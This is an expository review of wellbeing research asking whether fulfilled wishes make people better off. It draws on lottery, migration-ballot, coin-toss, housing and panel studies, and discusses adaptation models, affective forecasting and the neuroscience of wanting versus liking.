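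The National Endowment for Financial Education (NEFE) has no research showing that 70% of people who suddenly become wealthy squander the money within a few years. ABC News' *Jackpot! ... That's a Good Thing, Right?* credited the figure to NEFE when someone in Lincoln, Nebraska, won $365 million. Later versions claimed that 70% of lottery winners go bankrupt, and many people believe that most winners end up broke. NEFE disowns the figure in *Research Statistic on Financial Windfalls and Bankruptcy*. It never verified the figure, and believes that a participant mentioned it at a meeting of experts on life-changing events that NEFE held in 2001.

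Fortune (2016) reported a lower figure, that nearly a third of winners declare bankruptcy, and attributed it to the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards, a professional body.

Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2011), in *The Ticket to Easy Street?*, used bankruptcy records to compare people who won between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Florida Lottery with people who won small amounts. They concluded that a large prize postpones bankruptcy without preventing it. A preliminary version from 2008 covers 34,987 people who won more than $600 in the Fantasy 5 game between 1993 and 2002. Hankins and colleagues searched court records for people with the same name and county as a winner, and found that 1,934 winners (5.5%) had filed for bankruptcy within five years of winning.

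That is far below a third, let alone 70%. The winners went bankrupt about twice as often as other adults in Florida (just under 1% a year, compared with 0.5%), but so did people who won small prizes. Hankins and colleagues think this is probably because frequent players tend to have low incomes. Anyone who compared winners only with the general public could easily mistake the prize for the cause.

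In the first two years, large lottery winners went bankrupt about half as often as people who had won less than $10,000, a difference of 1.63 percentage points. From the third year to the fifth, their bankruptcy rate was 1.21 points higher. Over all five years, there was no detectable difference. Yet the typical large winner got $65,000, and the most indebted players owed about $52,000 in unsecured debt (debt with no house or car behind it), so most of them could have cleared it. Among the winners who did go bankrupt, those with large prizes had no more assets and no less debt than those with small ones.

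The prizes did not ruin people, but they did not save those heading for bankruptcy either. The study covers prizes of up to $150,000, so jackpots of many millions could do more damage. But most of the Swedish winners, some of whom had won far more than $150,000, still had much of the money years later.

Lottery winners in some places spend quickly. Fortune (2022) cites a 2001 study by Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote, which found that winners had saved only 16 cents of each dollar after about ten years. The article's author also found that people in their 20s, 30s and 40s who received an inheritance or a large gift quickly lost half of it through spending or poor investments. *Consumption Responses to Income Shocks through Lottery Winning* (Kim and Koh, 2025) found that winners in Singapore aged 50 to 70 spent about half of their prizes within twelve months.

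But "lost" is an odd word for money that people spent on things they wanted. SMU's *Winning big, spending fast* (2025), from the university where Kim works, reports that most of the extra spending in Singapore went on everyday goods, and little on cars or jewellery. Households with limited access to cash or credit spent more than twice as much of their winnings as others. That looks more like people buying what they had been going without than like recklessness. Spending the money quickly is evidence of a bad outcome only if it did the winners little good, or if they needed the money more later. The Florida bankruptcies suggest that some winners did need it more later.

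### A ballot for a new country

In 2002 New Zealand created 250 extra places a year for migrants from Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, and began filling them by random ballot. In *Miserable Migrants?*, Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2015) compared applicants who won the ballot with those who lost. Both groups had wanted to leave, which is not known of the comparison groups in most studies of migrants' happiness.

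According to the 2012 working paper by Stillman and colleagues, the odds of winning the ballot were about one in ten. Winners then had six months to find a full-time job in New Zealand, and 15% of them had not moved by the first survey. Comparing winners with losers would therefore understate the effect of moving. To correct for this, one can divide the difference between the two groups by the share of people whom the ballot caused to move. With invented numbers, if winners score 0.85 points higher on average and 85% of them moved, moving raised the score by 0.85 / 0.85 = 1 point.

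The migrants got the financial gain they had wished for. Within a year they were earning NZ$321 a week more than they would have in Tonga, where the average applicant who lost the ballot earned NZ$117. After about four years their household income was roughly four times what it would otherwise have been. The effects on their wellbeing were mixed.

| Measure | About one year after moving | About four years after moving |
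|---|---|---|
| How much of the past month they were happy (1 to 5) | No change | −0.8 |
| Four other mental health questions, added up (4 to 20) | +1.8 | +3 |
| How well their income met their needs (1 to 4) | Not asked | +0.2 |
| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest (1 to 10) | Not asked | No change |
| Place on a ladder of respect (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.9 |

The fall in happiness is large, a fifth of the length of the scale. But answers to the other four questions, about being calm, downhearted, cheerful and nervous, improved by an average of 0.75 points each. It is puzzling that people became less happy while a group of answers that includes cheerfulness got better. All five questions together form a standard mental health score, which rose by at least two points. A hedonist who cares about every pleasant and unpleasant feeling should probably give this score more weight than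 the single question about happiness.

The loss of respect is easier to understand. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants in Tonga and had earned more than about 73% of the population. In New Zealand they started out as farmhands, janitors and labourers, earning three-quarters of the typical wage. The accountant could lose respect in a similar way, since she may be the senior person in her Leeds office but would be one of forty in London.

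The sample was small, and the researchers re-interviewed only 75 of the 124 households that had lost the ballot. The results barely changed when they included only people who answered both times, so the missing households are less likely to explain the results.

The migrants thought they had done well. When Stillman and colleagues asked them to place their old lives in Tonga on the same ladders, men put their current lives about three-quarters of a step above their old ones for wealth and two-thirds of a step above for respect. But comparison with people who lost the ballot shows no rise on the wealth ladder and a fall on the respect ladder. Stillman and colleagues suggest that migrants judged their old lives by New Zealand standards and so ranked them lower. If so, people whose wish has come true can sincerely report an improvement that did not happen. Only one of the migrants in the sample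 went back within four years, but this doesn't show that the others were better off, because someone who misremembers her old life may stay for that reason.

### Letting a coin decide

In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt launched a website for people who could not make up their minds. They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and tossed a virtual coin, with one side for making the change and the other for leaving things as they were. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses, with follow-up surveys two and six months later.

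People did listen to the coin, at least a little. For important decisions, those who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. Levitt could then estimate the effect of the change by the same kind of division as in the Tongan study. Six months on, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on average, on what Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, an earlier version, describes as a scale from 1 to 10. If the coin affected happiness only by prompting 11.2% of people to change course, the effect on them was

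0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points.

The effect is very large, with a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.4 points. At two months the estimate was 0.55 points and could have been due to chance. Minor decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair or go on a diet, had no detectable effect on happiness at six months.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error, so two of the estimates are of no use to the accountant. For people who asked whether to quit their job, the estimated gain was 5.2 points, which is hard to believe when the average person was already close to 7 out of 10. For those who asked whether to move, the coin had hardly affected whether they had moved after two months, and the calculation gave a gain of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

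The estimate may also be biased, because only 8,159 six-month surveys came back. It would be too high if replies came disproportionately from people who followed a coin toss in favour of change and were pleased with the result. Levitt examined this and other biases and concluded that they probably exaggerate the coin's influence on decisions more than the effect of those decisions on happiness. He also acknowledges that his participants were unusual. They tended to be young, male, highly educated and willing to let a coin toss decide a serious question. His conclusion that people may be too cautious about major changes is plausible for people like them, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

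These people were also undecided, and the coin toss pushed some of them towards change rather than granting a settled wish. The study therefore offers little evidence about people who already know what they want, and most requests to an assistant probably come from people who do, or think they do.

Two months after a coin toss about a minor decision, people who had made a change because of the coin were much more likely to say that they had decided correctly, but they were no happier. Across all the decisions, the correlation between happiness and believing one had chosen correctly was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Like the migrants' memories of Tonga, this is a reason for an assistant to distrust a user's "I'm glad I did it" as a measure of whether the user's life has improved.

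### Worse off in which sense?

None of these studies shows that getting a wish typically leaves people worse off on balance. The strongest evidence of a loss comes from the Tongan migrants, who were less happy and felt less respected than they would have at home. Most people would probably say the migrants traded some happiness and standing for calm, income and freedom from low mood, but anyone who thinks happiness or standing matters far more than those gains could call the result a loss overall.

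*No lasting gain* has better support, but only for particular outcomes. The American trial found no benefit to mental health and was large enough to rule out even a small one. The Florida prizes did not lower the five-year risk of bankruptcy. Neither finding covers life satisfaction, on which Swedish winners were still ahead after more than five years.

A few trials tested whether granting a wish helps people less than using the same resources another way. Orkin and Ridley describe an experiment with refugees in Bangladesh who had little chance of finding work. Some did a paid job and others received the same amount of money without working. The job improved mental health four times as much as the money alone. Most people would presumably say they prefer the money without the work, so an AI that followed that preference would have chosen the less helpful option. But cash does not always do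 worse than more targeted help. In Kenya, cash improved symptoms of depression or anxiety by 0.16 SD, while a more expensive course of psychotherapy had no detectable effect after a year.

*Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* describes another Kenyan trial, which tested a wish many busy people have, for more free time. In a poor district of Nairobi, 1,070 working mothers received three weeks of time-saving services, three weeks of cash, or neither. All three groups reported better wellbeing and less stress, by similar amounts. Without the group that received neither, the researchers would have credited the services and the cash with an improvement that happened anyway.

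*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* reports the most direct test. Researchers compared giving low-income Kenyans an aid programme, such as farming advice, farm supplies or poultry, with giving them its cost in cash. They first found out how much cash each person would accept instead of the programme, which showed who valued it at more than its cost and who preferred the cash. Then they assigned people to one or the other at random, so some got the option they valued more and others got the one they valued less.

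If people know what will do them most good, the first group should have ended up better off. The researchers measured preferences in several ways and found no discernible link between getting the preferred option and wellbeing. People may have predicted badly, or the options may have been about equally useful. The valuations may also have been too rough to reveal a modest link. Unlike a lottery, though, this design separates whether help makes people better off from whether it helps more when it is the help they wanted. The cash trials give fairly strong evidence for the first, at least for poor people, but this trial found no sign of the second.

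## How the benefit of a fulfilled wish changes over time

In the American cash trial, recipients' stress fell at first, but the improvement wore off while they were still getting $1,000 every month. One possible reason is *adaptation*, in which a change's effect on wellbeing fades while the change itself lasts. In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the most pessimistic version, a "hedonic treadmill" on which people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral. If that were true, an assistant could grant a person's every wish without improving how she felt for long.

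### Three ways for a benefit to fade

Feelings respond less to a condition the longer it stays the same. The accountant's first London payslip may delight her, but her twelfth probably won't, even though it buys the same things. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, compare this adjustment to eyesight. Someone who comes indoors from bright sun can hardly see, but once her eyes have adjusted she can notice one bulb failing among hundreds. Emotional adjustment may be useful in a similar way, by freeing a person's attention for things she can still change.

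Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish this kind of adjustment from becoming jaded. In their example, a prisoner newly placed in a seven-foot cell compares it with freedom, so a nine-foot cell would seem almost as bad. Once seven feet has become normal, he is less miserable but cares much more about the extra two feet. A jaded prisoner would care about neither the small cell nor the extra space. Jaded people therefore stop asking for more, while people who have adjusted to a granted wish may want the next small improvement more than they did before.

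People's standards can also rise as their circumstances improve. In *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (subjective wellbeing), Schimmack (2026) treats life satisfaction as a comparison between a person's life and her ideals. If her ideals rise as fast as her circumstances improve, her satisfaction stays flat, even though her life is better by her old standard. The accountant, for example, might start to compare her salary with those of her new colleagues. Schimmack expects rising standards to matter most where people compare themselves with others, as with income, and fading feelings to matter most where the pleasure came from novelty, as with a new home. The two are hard to tell apart in surveys, especially since people may also change how they use the scale.

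A person's standards can rise even before her wish comes true. Frederick and Loewenstein cite evidence that prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, and that escape attempts often happen near the end. Perhaps the prisoners are already comparing their cells with life outside. A job offer could make the accountant's last weeks in Leeds more frustrating in the same way.

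The third process is the *contrast effect*, in which ordinary pleasures seem weaker after an exceptionally good event. A theory by the psychologist Allen Parducci may explain why. He thought people judge an event both by where it falls in the range between their worst and best experiences and by its rank among those experiences. Suppose a travelling salesman earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and $90 on his first five days. The $90 is good by range, because the midpoint is $50, but poor by rank, because three of the other four days brought in more. If he then earns $1,000 on one lucky day, the midpoint rises to $500 and the $90 looks dismal by range, but its rank hardly changes. An exceptional event should therefore spoil ordinary ones only to the extent that people judge by range.

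There is little evidence that contrast does lasting harm. The 1978 lottery winners rated everyday pleasures lower than other people did, but in Apouey and Clark's much larger British sample, bigger winners were better able to enjoy their normal activities. Frederick and Loewenstein also cite Parducci's reading of memoirs by Russians who lost their fortunes when they fled the 1917 revolution. These émigrés seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept judging their circumstances by their former wealth. But they had lost a whole way of life, which is different from having had one wonderful evening. People also don't treat every windfall as a new standard, and a Christmas bonus probably doesn't make them less satisfied with their January salary.

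### A simple model

A simple model helps to show when fading could leave someone worse off. It has two parts: the level of a person's circumstances, and an adaptation level, which is the standard she has got used to. The benefit she feels is the gap between them. In each period, the standard moves a fixed share *k* of the way towards her current level:

benefit now = level now − standard now

next standard = standard now + *k* × benefit now

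She never adapts if *k* is 0, and adapts completely by the next period if it is 1. Frederick and Loewenstein describe this as a widely used way to represent adaptation.

Suppose a wish permanently raises someone's circumstances by 10 points, and *k* is one half.

| Period | Level | Standard | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
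| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 |

The benefits add up to 10 / *k* = 20. They shrink but never turn negative, because the standard approaches the new level without passing it. In this model, a lasting gain therefore cannot leave a person worse off, however quickly she adapts.

If she loses the gain after she has fully adapted, her level falls to 0 while her standard is still 10. She then feels −10, −5, −2.5 and so on, which adds up to −20 and cancels the whole benefit. The total is also zero if she loses the gain sooner. After two periods, for example, she has felt 15 points of benefit and her standard is 7.5, so losing the gain then leads to 15 points of loss. In every period, her standard changes by *k* times the benefit she feels, so her total benefit equals the net change in her standard divided by *k*, which is zero whenever her standard ends up where it began.

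Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the model with a week in the life of an encyclopedia salesman. He is used to three sales a day, and from Monday to Sunday he makes 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5. With *k* at one half, Tuesday's five sales feel like +2, but Friday's five feel like −1 because Wednesday's twelve have raised his standard. If he goes on making five sales a day, his total benefit settles at (5 − 3) / ½ = 4, the same as if he had gone straight from three sales to five, so Wednesday's high adds nothing in the long run. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) quotes a harsher remark by the psychologist David Myers: "if superhigh points are rare, we're better off without them". That would be true only if the later disappointment outweighed the high point, and in this model the two are equal.

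The harm of losing a gain could outweigh the benefit of having had it if people adapt faster to gains than to losses, as Michal Strahilevitz and Loewenstein have proposed. If *k* stays at one half for gains but is one quarter for losses, the gain still brings 20 points of benefit, but losing it does 10 / ¼ = 40 points of harm. If the accountant's new firm dismisses her after two years and she ends up back in a job like her old one, she could be worse off than if she had never left.

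The model also leaves out pleasures that don't depend on comparison. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that an average pizza still tastes good, although an average exam grade may disappoint someone who is used to better. They suggest adding a constant for whatever is pleasant about an experience in itself. Suppose a wish brings 10 points of benefit at first, and 4 of them come from such pleasures. The benefit then falls from 10 to 7 to 5.5, and keeps falling towards 4. If the accountant dislikes her present work and would enjoy the new work, that part of the benefit need not fade.

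### Jobs, disabilities and partners

Panel studies can show how far people adapt to real changes. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, drew on them to propose five revisions of Brickman and Campbell's theory:

- People return to a level above neutral. In one international survey, 80% said they were very or quite happy.
- This level differs between people, partly because of temperament.
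- Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions, so there is no single level to return to.
- A person's usual level can change. In a 17-year German study, 24% of people were at a significantly different level in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had moved by about two SDs or more.
- People differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

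Marriage illustrates the last point. On average, Germans were no more satisfied some years after marrying than before. But those who reacted most positively to marrying were often still above their old level many years later, while others had a lasting decline. People differed almost as much in how their satisfaction changed as in how satisfied they were originally. An average that returns to its starting point is therefore a poor guide to what one person will gain from getting her wish.

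Clark and colleagues tested six events in the same German panel, using twenty years of interviews and more than 130,000 yearly observations. They compared each person's satisfaction in the years around an event with the same person's satisfaction at other times, so permanent differences in cheerfulness between people could not distort the results. For marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, they could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation. This is weaker than showing that people adapted completely, particularly for widowed men, because the sample included only 123 of them. Diener and colleagues, using other analyses of the same panel, describe the effects of divorce and layoffs as long-lasting, and say that widowed people had recovered almost fully after about eight years. Widowhood and marriage come closest to the simple model.

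Unemployment doesn't fit the idea of adaptation well. If people adapted to being out of work, their satisfaction should recover while they were still unemployed. A new job should then make them more satisfied than people who had never lost one, because they would have got used to not having a job. According to Schimmack, studies have found neither pattern. Satisfaction stays low until people find work and then rises, with no honeymoon period. Clark and colleagues also found little sign of adaptation, especially among men. Diener and colleagues believed that satisfaction stayed somewhat lower even after people found new jobs, but Schimmack reports that this result did not hold up in studies with better controls.

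Schimmack thinks that most of the effect of unemployment comes from its effect on income, because unemployed Germans were about a point less satisfied with their household's income than other people were, but the gap was smaller for other parts of life. In the experiment with refugees in Bangladesh, however, paid work improved their mental health far more than the same money without work, which suggests that income is not the whole explanation.

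Disability also seems to have lasting effects. Diener and colleagues describe two large panels that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and hardly recovered. People whom the authorities had certified as completely disabled were 1.2 SDs below their old level. Schimmack warns that many of these people were old and in declining health, so their circumstances may have been getting worse all the time. In the simple model, a standard never catches up with a moving level. If someone's health falls by 2 points every period and *k* is one half, she ends up permanently 2 / ½ = 4 points below neutral, even though she is adapting as fast as anyone else. (By the same arithmetic, a steady improvement of 2 points a period would keep her 4 points above it.)

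Another study that Schimmack reviews compared people born with a mobility disability with people who acquired one later. Those born with it were more satisfied with their lives, even when compared with people who had acquired theirs decades earlier. If people adapted only by getting used to a condition, the gap should have closed over time. Schimmack attributes it to the fact that people who have always had a disability form their ideals around it, while those who acquire one have to revise ideals they formed earlier. But the study did not follow the same people over time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

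Of these events, perhaps only marriage is a fulfilled wish, and its measured benefit depends on when the wish is counted as granted, because few people go straight from being single to being married. Schimmack points to a 2006 study by Anke Zimmermann and Richard Easterlin, which found that single Germans became happier when they moved in with a partner and happier still in the year before the wedding. Afterwards their satisfaction fell back to its level when they lived together, but stayed higher than when they were single. Studies that used the years just before the wedding as their baseline therefore missed part of the benefit.

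Schimmack also grouped Germans by whether they had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016. Those with a partner at all three dates averaged 7.27 out of 10 for life satisfaction, compared with 7.30 for those who had found one by 2012, 7.31 for those who had found one by 2016, and 6.70 for those with no partner at any of the dates. People whose relationships were at least eight years old were about as satisfied as those whose relationships were new, contrary to what the treadmill theory implies.

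But these comparisons are between different people, and happier people are more likely to find partners, so the gap of 0.57 points is probably larger than the effect of having one. The wish for a partner is common, and 87% of the participants said at every interview that a partnership was important to them. Only 88 people were lifelong singles who consistently cared little about having a partner. They had what they wanted, but they were less satisfied with their lives than the others. This group is too small to support a firm conclusion, and some of them may have stopped caring because they had been unhappy or had failed to find anyone.

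### Better houses for families in slums

Both a panel study and an experiment have examined housing. The panel study, a German one that Schimmack co-wrote, followed people from five years before they moved home to five years after. Their satisfaction with their housing rose after the move and stayed above its earlier level, but their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changed at any point. Most of them already had decent homes, though, and Frederick and Loewenstein, among others, have suggested that people adapt less to improvements in basic necessities.

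Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, tested that idea in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. A charity called TECHO was replacing slum dwellings made of cardboard, tin and plastic with prefabricated houses. Each house measured 18 square metres and had a solid roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. TECHO could not afford a house for every eligible family, so it drew lots within each settlement. The draw covered 2,373 families in 74 settlements, according to the working paper (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015). A house was priced at less than $1,000, and winners had to pay a tenth of that. Roughly one winner in seven could not afford to and got no house.

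The charity built houses in some settlements earlier than in others. When interviewers returned, families in the early settlements had had their houses for about 24 months on average, and those in the later ones for about 16. Everyone answered questions about the house and their quality of life, and the first version of the working paper, by Galiani and colleagues, gives the share who were satisfied or very satisfied.

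| Satisfied with | Families that lost the draw | Winners' advantage at about 16 months | Winners' advantage at about 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Floor | 37% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Walls | 30% | 29 points | 13 points |
| Roof | 32% | 29 points | 17 points |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 25 points | 13 points |

After two years, the winners were still ahead on every measure, but their advantage in quality of life was 60% smaller than at 16 months. It was large at first, at about 0.48 SD, and the remaining 0.25 SD is more than cash transfers usually achieve.

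Galiani and colleagues forecast that the gain in life satisfaction would fade completely within about 28 months. They used a fitted model of adaptation to extend the decline beyond their last measurement. Schimmack writes that the gain had faded by then, but nobody measured it that late. If the gain kept shrinking at its average pace between 16 and 24 months, rather than as the model predicts, about a quarter of it would be left at 28 months.

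The estimated drop of 12 percentage points is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 22. The simple model also casts doubt on the estimate. If the advantage had shrunk by 60% every eight months from the beginning, it would have been 20 / 0.4 = 50 points at eight months and 50 / 0.4 = 125 points on the day the families moved in. Both figures are impossible, because only 47% of the families that lost the draw were not already satisfied, so the advantage could not exceed 47 points. Either the fading sped up after the first year, or the true drop was smaller. A drop of up to about 7 points would fit steady fading from the start and lies well within the confidence interval.

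The charity started in whichever settlements first had a complete list of eligible families, so the order was not random either (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018, *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*). The researchers found no significant differences between early and late settlements before the building began. Still, the evidence of fading comes from comparing different families in different places, not from a random draw like the evidence that the houses helped.

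If the advantage really did shrink, deterioration of the houses does not seem to explain it. When interviewers inspected them, the floors and roofs were about as good in the early settlements as in the late ones, although the winners' lead in number of rooms was smaller in the early settlements (0.04 rooms against 0.27, a difference that was only marginally significant). Incomes had not fallen. The winners' standing among their neighbours did not seem to matter either, because the advantage faded equally among better-off and worse-off families. Galiani and colleagues conclude that people got used to their houses.

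Rising standards are another possibility. When the researchers asked families where and how they would choose to live, winners who had been in their houses longer did not aim higher than those who had moved in more recently. This counts against the idea, but not decisively, because a family could have the same plans as before and still judge its present house more strictly.

The gap in satisfaction may also have narrowed because seeing the new houses first made the losers of the draw discontented and they later got over it, without any change in the winners. At 16 months, city families that had lost were 56% more likely than winners to want better housing within the settlement, and eight months later this difference had gone. Galiani and colleagues reply that the losers' satisfaction never fell below where it had started. Only 27% of all families were satisfied with their quality of life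 before the building began, and this share had roughly doubled even among the losers. But envy could still have slowed that rise.

Schimmack prefers an explanation based on attention, in which people who think about their lives as a whole think of their relationships, work and health, and stop thinking about their house unless someone asks about it. This would explain the German results well but the slum experiment less well, because interviewers there asked specifically about the walls, the roof and the protection from rain, and the winners' lead in satisfaction with them still shrank by about half. According to the first version of the working paper, even the question about quality of life concerned the family's life "in that house".

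On any of these readings, the winners still had a drier and safer place to live than they would have had otherwise. The philosopher Alex Gregory argues that levels of happiness could never track how good a person's circumstances are in absolute terms, because happiness and goodness have different kinds of scale. If he is right, a family that has stopped feeling glad about its roof may still benefit from it as much as ever. A hedonist would say the roof now benefits the family only to the extent that it still prevents discomfort and illness.

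### When gains fade faster than losses

Most wishes bring losses as well as gains, and the two may fade at different speeds. Suppose the accountant's move gives her a lasting gain of 10 points from her salary, to which she adapts with a *k* of one half, and a lasting loss of 4 points from seeing less of her friends, to which she adapts with a *k* of only one tenth. She is 6 points better off in the first period and 1.4 points better off in the second. By the third she is 0.7 points worse off, even though her salary hasn't fallen, because the gain has shrunk to 2.5 points while the loss is still 3.2. Over the long run, the gain adds up to 10 / ½ = 20 points and the loss to 4 / ⅒ = 40.

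These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a wish like hers. Galiani and colleagues cite a German panel study by Rafael Di Tella and others in which people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. They also mention the hypothesis that people never adapt to changes in their relative status. Together, these could explain why the Tongan migrants, who gained income but lost respect, were less happy after four years than they would have been at home, but not after one year. But their answers to the other mental health questions improved over the same period, which this explanation does not predict. Some gains, such as those from partnership, hardly seem to fade at all.

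Schimmack suggests that a life event matters most for how it changes ordinary days, so a long commute may matter more than the view from a house in the country. The accountant would commute every morning but think about her salary mainly on payday. If an assistant asked her in the first month whether taking the job had been a good idea, she could truthfully say yes, and the assistant could not tell from her answer that the balance between salary and commute was about to change.

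## Why people ask for things that do not make them happier

The accountant could also have gone wrong before she moved, when she was deciding what to ask for. To turn a vague dissatisfaction into a request, she had to picture a new job, guess how it would feel to have it, and want it enough to act. She may have guessed badly, wanted something she would not enjoy, or chosen a kind of goal that does little for people's wellbeing. Or she may have known that the job would not make her happier and wanted it for some other reason, in which case she made no mistake.

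### Predicting how it will feel

Psychologists call people's predictions of how an event will make them feel *affective forecasting*. People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but often overestimate how much it will affect their happiness, according to *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that researches wellbeing.

Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues did much of the work behind this claim. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies of how long people expect bad feelings to last. In one, assistant professors awaiting a decision on a permanent post expected a refusal to cause lasting distress, but it generally didn't. Gilbert and colleagues think people make this mistake because they don't notice the mental processes that soften bad experiences (the "psychological immune system").

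Many requests are attempts to avoid something unpleasant. Someone who overestimates how long a rejection would hurt may ask an assistant to find her a safe job instead of one she would like more. Levitt concluded from his coin-toss study that people may be too cautious about major changes, and overestimating how long setbacks hurt could be one reason.

Good events need a different explanation, because nobody needs to recover from them. The usual one is the *focusing illusion*, or focalism, in which people thinking about a future event concentrate on it and forget how much else will be on their minds when it comes. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study from 2000 in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When the researchers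 first had fans consider what else was likely to occupy them, the error shrank but did not disappear.

People also tend to imagine a change instead of the condition that follows it. Happier Lives Institute gives the example of guessing how happy a blind person is, where most people imagine becoming blind rather than being blind. The accountant may likewise have imagined getting the job, with the phone call and the celebratory dinner, rather than having it in her second November, when she would have adapted to at least part of the change.

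But an exaggerated forecast leads to a bad wish only if it changes what a person chooses. Suppose the accountant expects a job in London to raise her life satisfaction by 2 points and one in Manchester to raise it by 1, when the true figures are 1 and 0.5. She has doubled both gains but still ranks the jobs correctly. She may choose badly if she exaggerates the gains more than the losses. Suppose the London job would also lower her satisfaction by 1.5 points because she would lose evenings with friends. If she expects to lose only 0.5 points, because the advertisement mentions the salary but not the evenings, she forecasts a net gain of 1.5 points and ends up with a net loss of 0.5.

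### Is the error in the forecast or in the question?

In a typical forecasting experiment, researchers ask people to imagine, for example, that their candidate has won an election, and to predict how happy they will be in general a few days later. After the election, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misread the first question and, because they have just imagined the victory, predict how happy they will feel when they are thinking about it.

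Suppose a supporter predicts that she will feel 8 on a scale from 1 to 9 after the election. Afterwards she feels 8 whenever she thinks about the result, but only 6 in general. Researchers would record an error of 2 points, although she correctly predicted how she would feel about the result, which is what she thought they were asking.

To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed 439 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. They analysed the answers of the 394 who clearly preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, half of the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if each man won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about the victory itself. One to three days after the vote, some students from each half reported how happy they were in general, and the others reported how happy they were about the result.

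Students accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the result. They overestimated only when they predicted their feelings in general and later reported them without any mention of the election. In further studies, most participants misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and a clearer version significantly reduced the overestimate. Levine and colleagues accept that the focusing illusion is real, but conclude that the usual procedure makes it look bigger than it is.

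They also pooled the results of earlier experiments. Wilson and Gilbert attacked this analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), arguing that Levine's team had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified the rest badly, miscoded some, and averaged together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Levine's team replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they excluded and recoded results as their critics recommended.

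The size of the error is therefore still disputed, at least for predictions of how strongly people will feel at a given moment. Levine and colleagues did not directly test whether people can predict how long a feeling will last. That was the subject of the 1998 studies, and it matters more for a wish meant to improve someone's life.

Their findings are also less reassuring for someone making a wish than for someone taking part in an experiment. They cite a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, people still felt intensely anxious, sad and angry about them, but their everyday moods were no different from before. Similarly, the accountant could be right that she will feel proud whenever she thinks about her new job, but wrong about how she will feel on an ordinary Tuesday. If she asks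 herself "How happy will I be in London?" but answers "How happy will I be about London?", she has made the same mistake as the students, even though no psychologist chose the wording.

### Wanting without liking

Some wishes may not depend on a forecast. In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain has separate systems for "wanting" a reward and for liking it. Their term "wanting" is narrower than the everyday word. It means a pull towards a reward, often set off by a cue such as the sight of a drink. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system of vulnerable people increasingly sensitive to such cues, without making them enjoy the drug any more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence.

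Dopamine carries signals in the brain, and most researchers once thought it produced pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can see whether a rat likes a taste. When experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they still licked their lips normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more without liking it more.

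An experiment with rats shows that wanting can occur without liking. Rats normally touch a rod that gives electric shocks once or twice, then avoid it. Researchers paired the rod with stimulation of the amygdala, a part of the brain that can activate the "wanting" system. The rats then kept going back to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant.

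Studies of people also suggest that wanting something is separate from liking it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as anyone else does. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as urges to gamble, shop or binge eat. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high but did not grow.

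In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour may be close to that of Parfit's imagined addict, who craves a dose that brings no pleasure.

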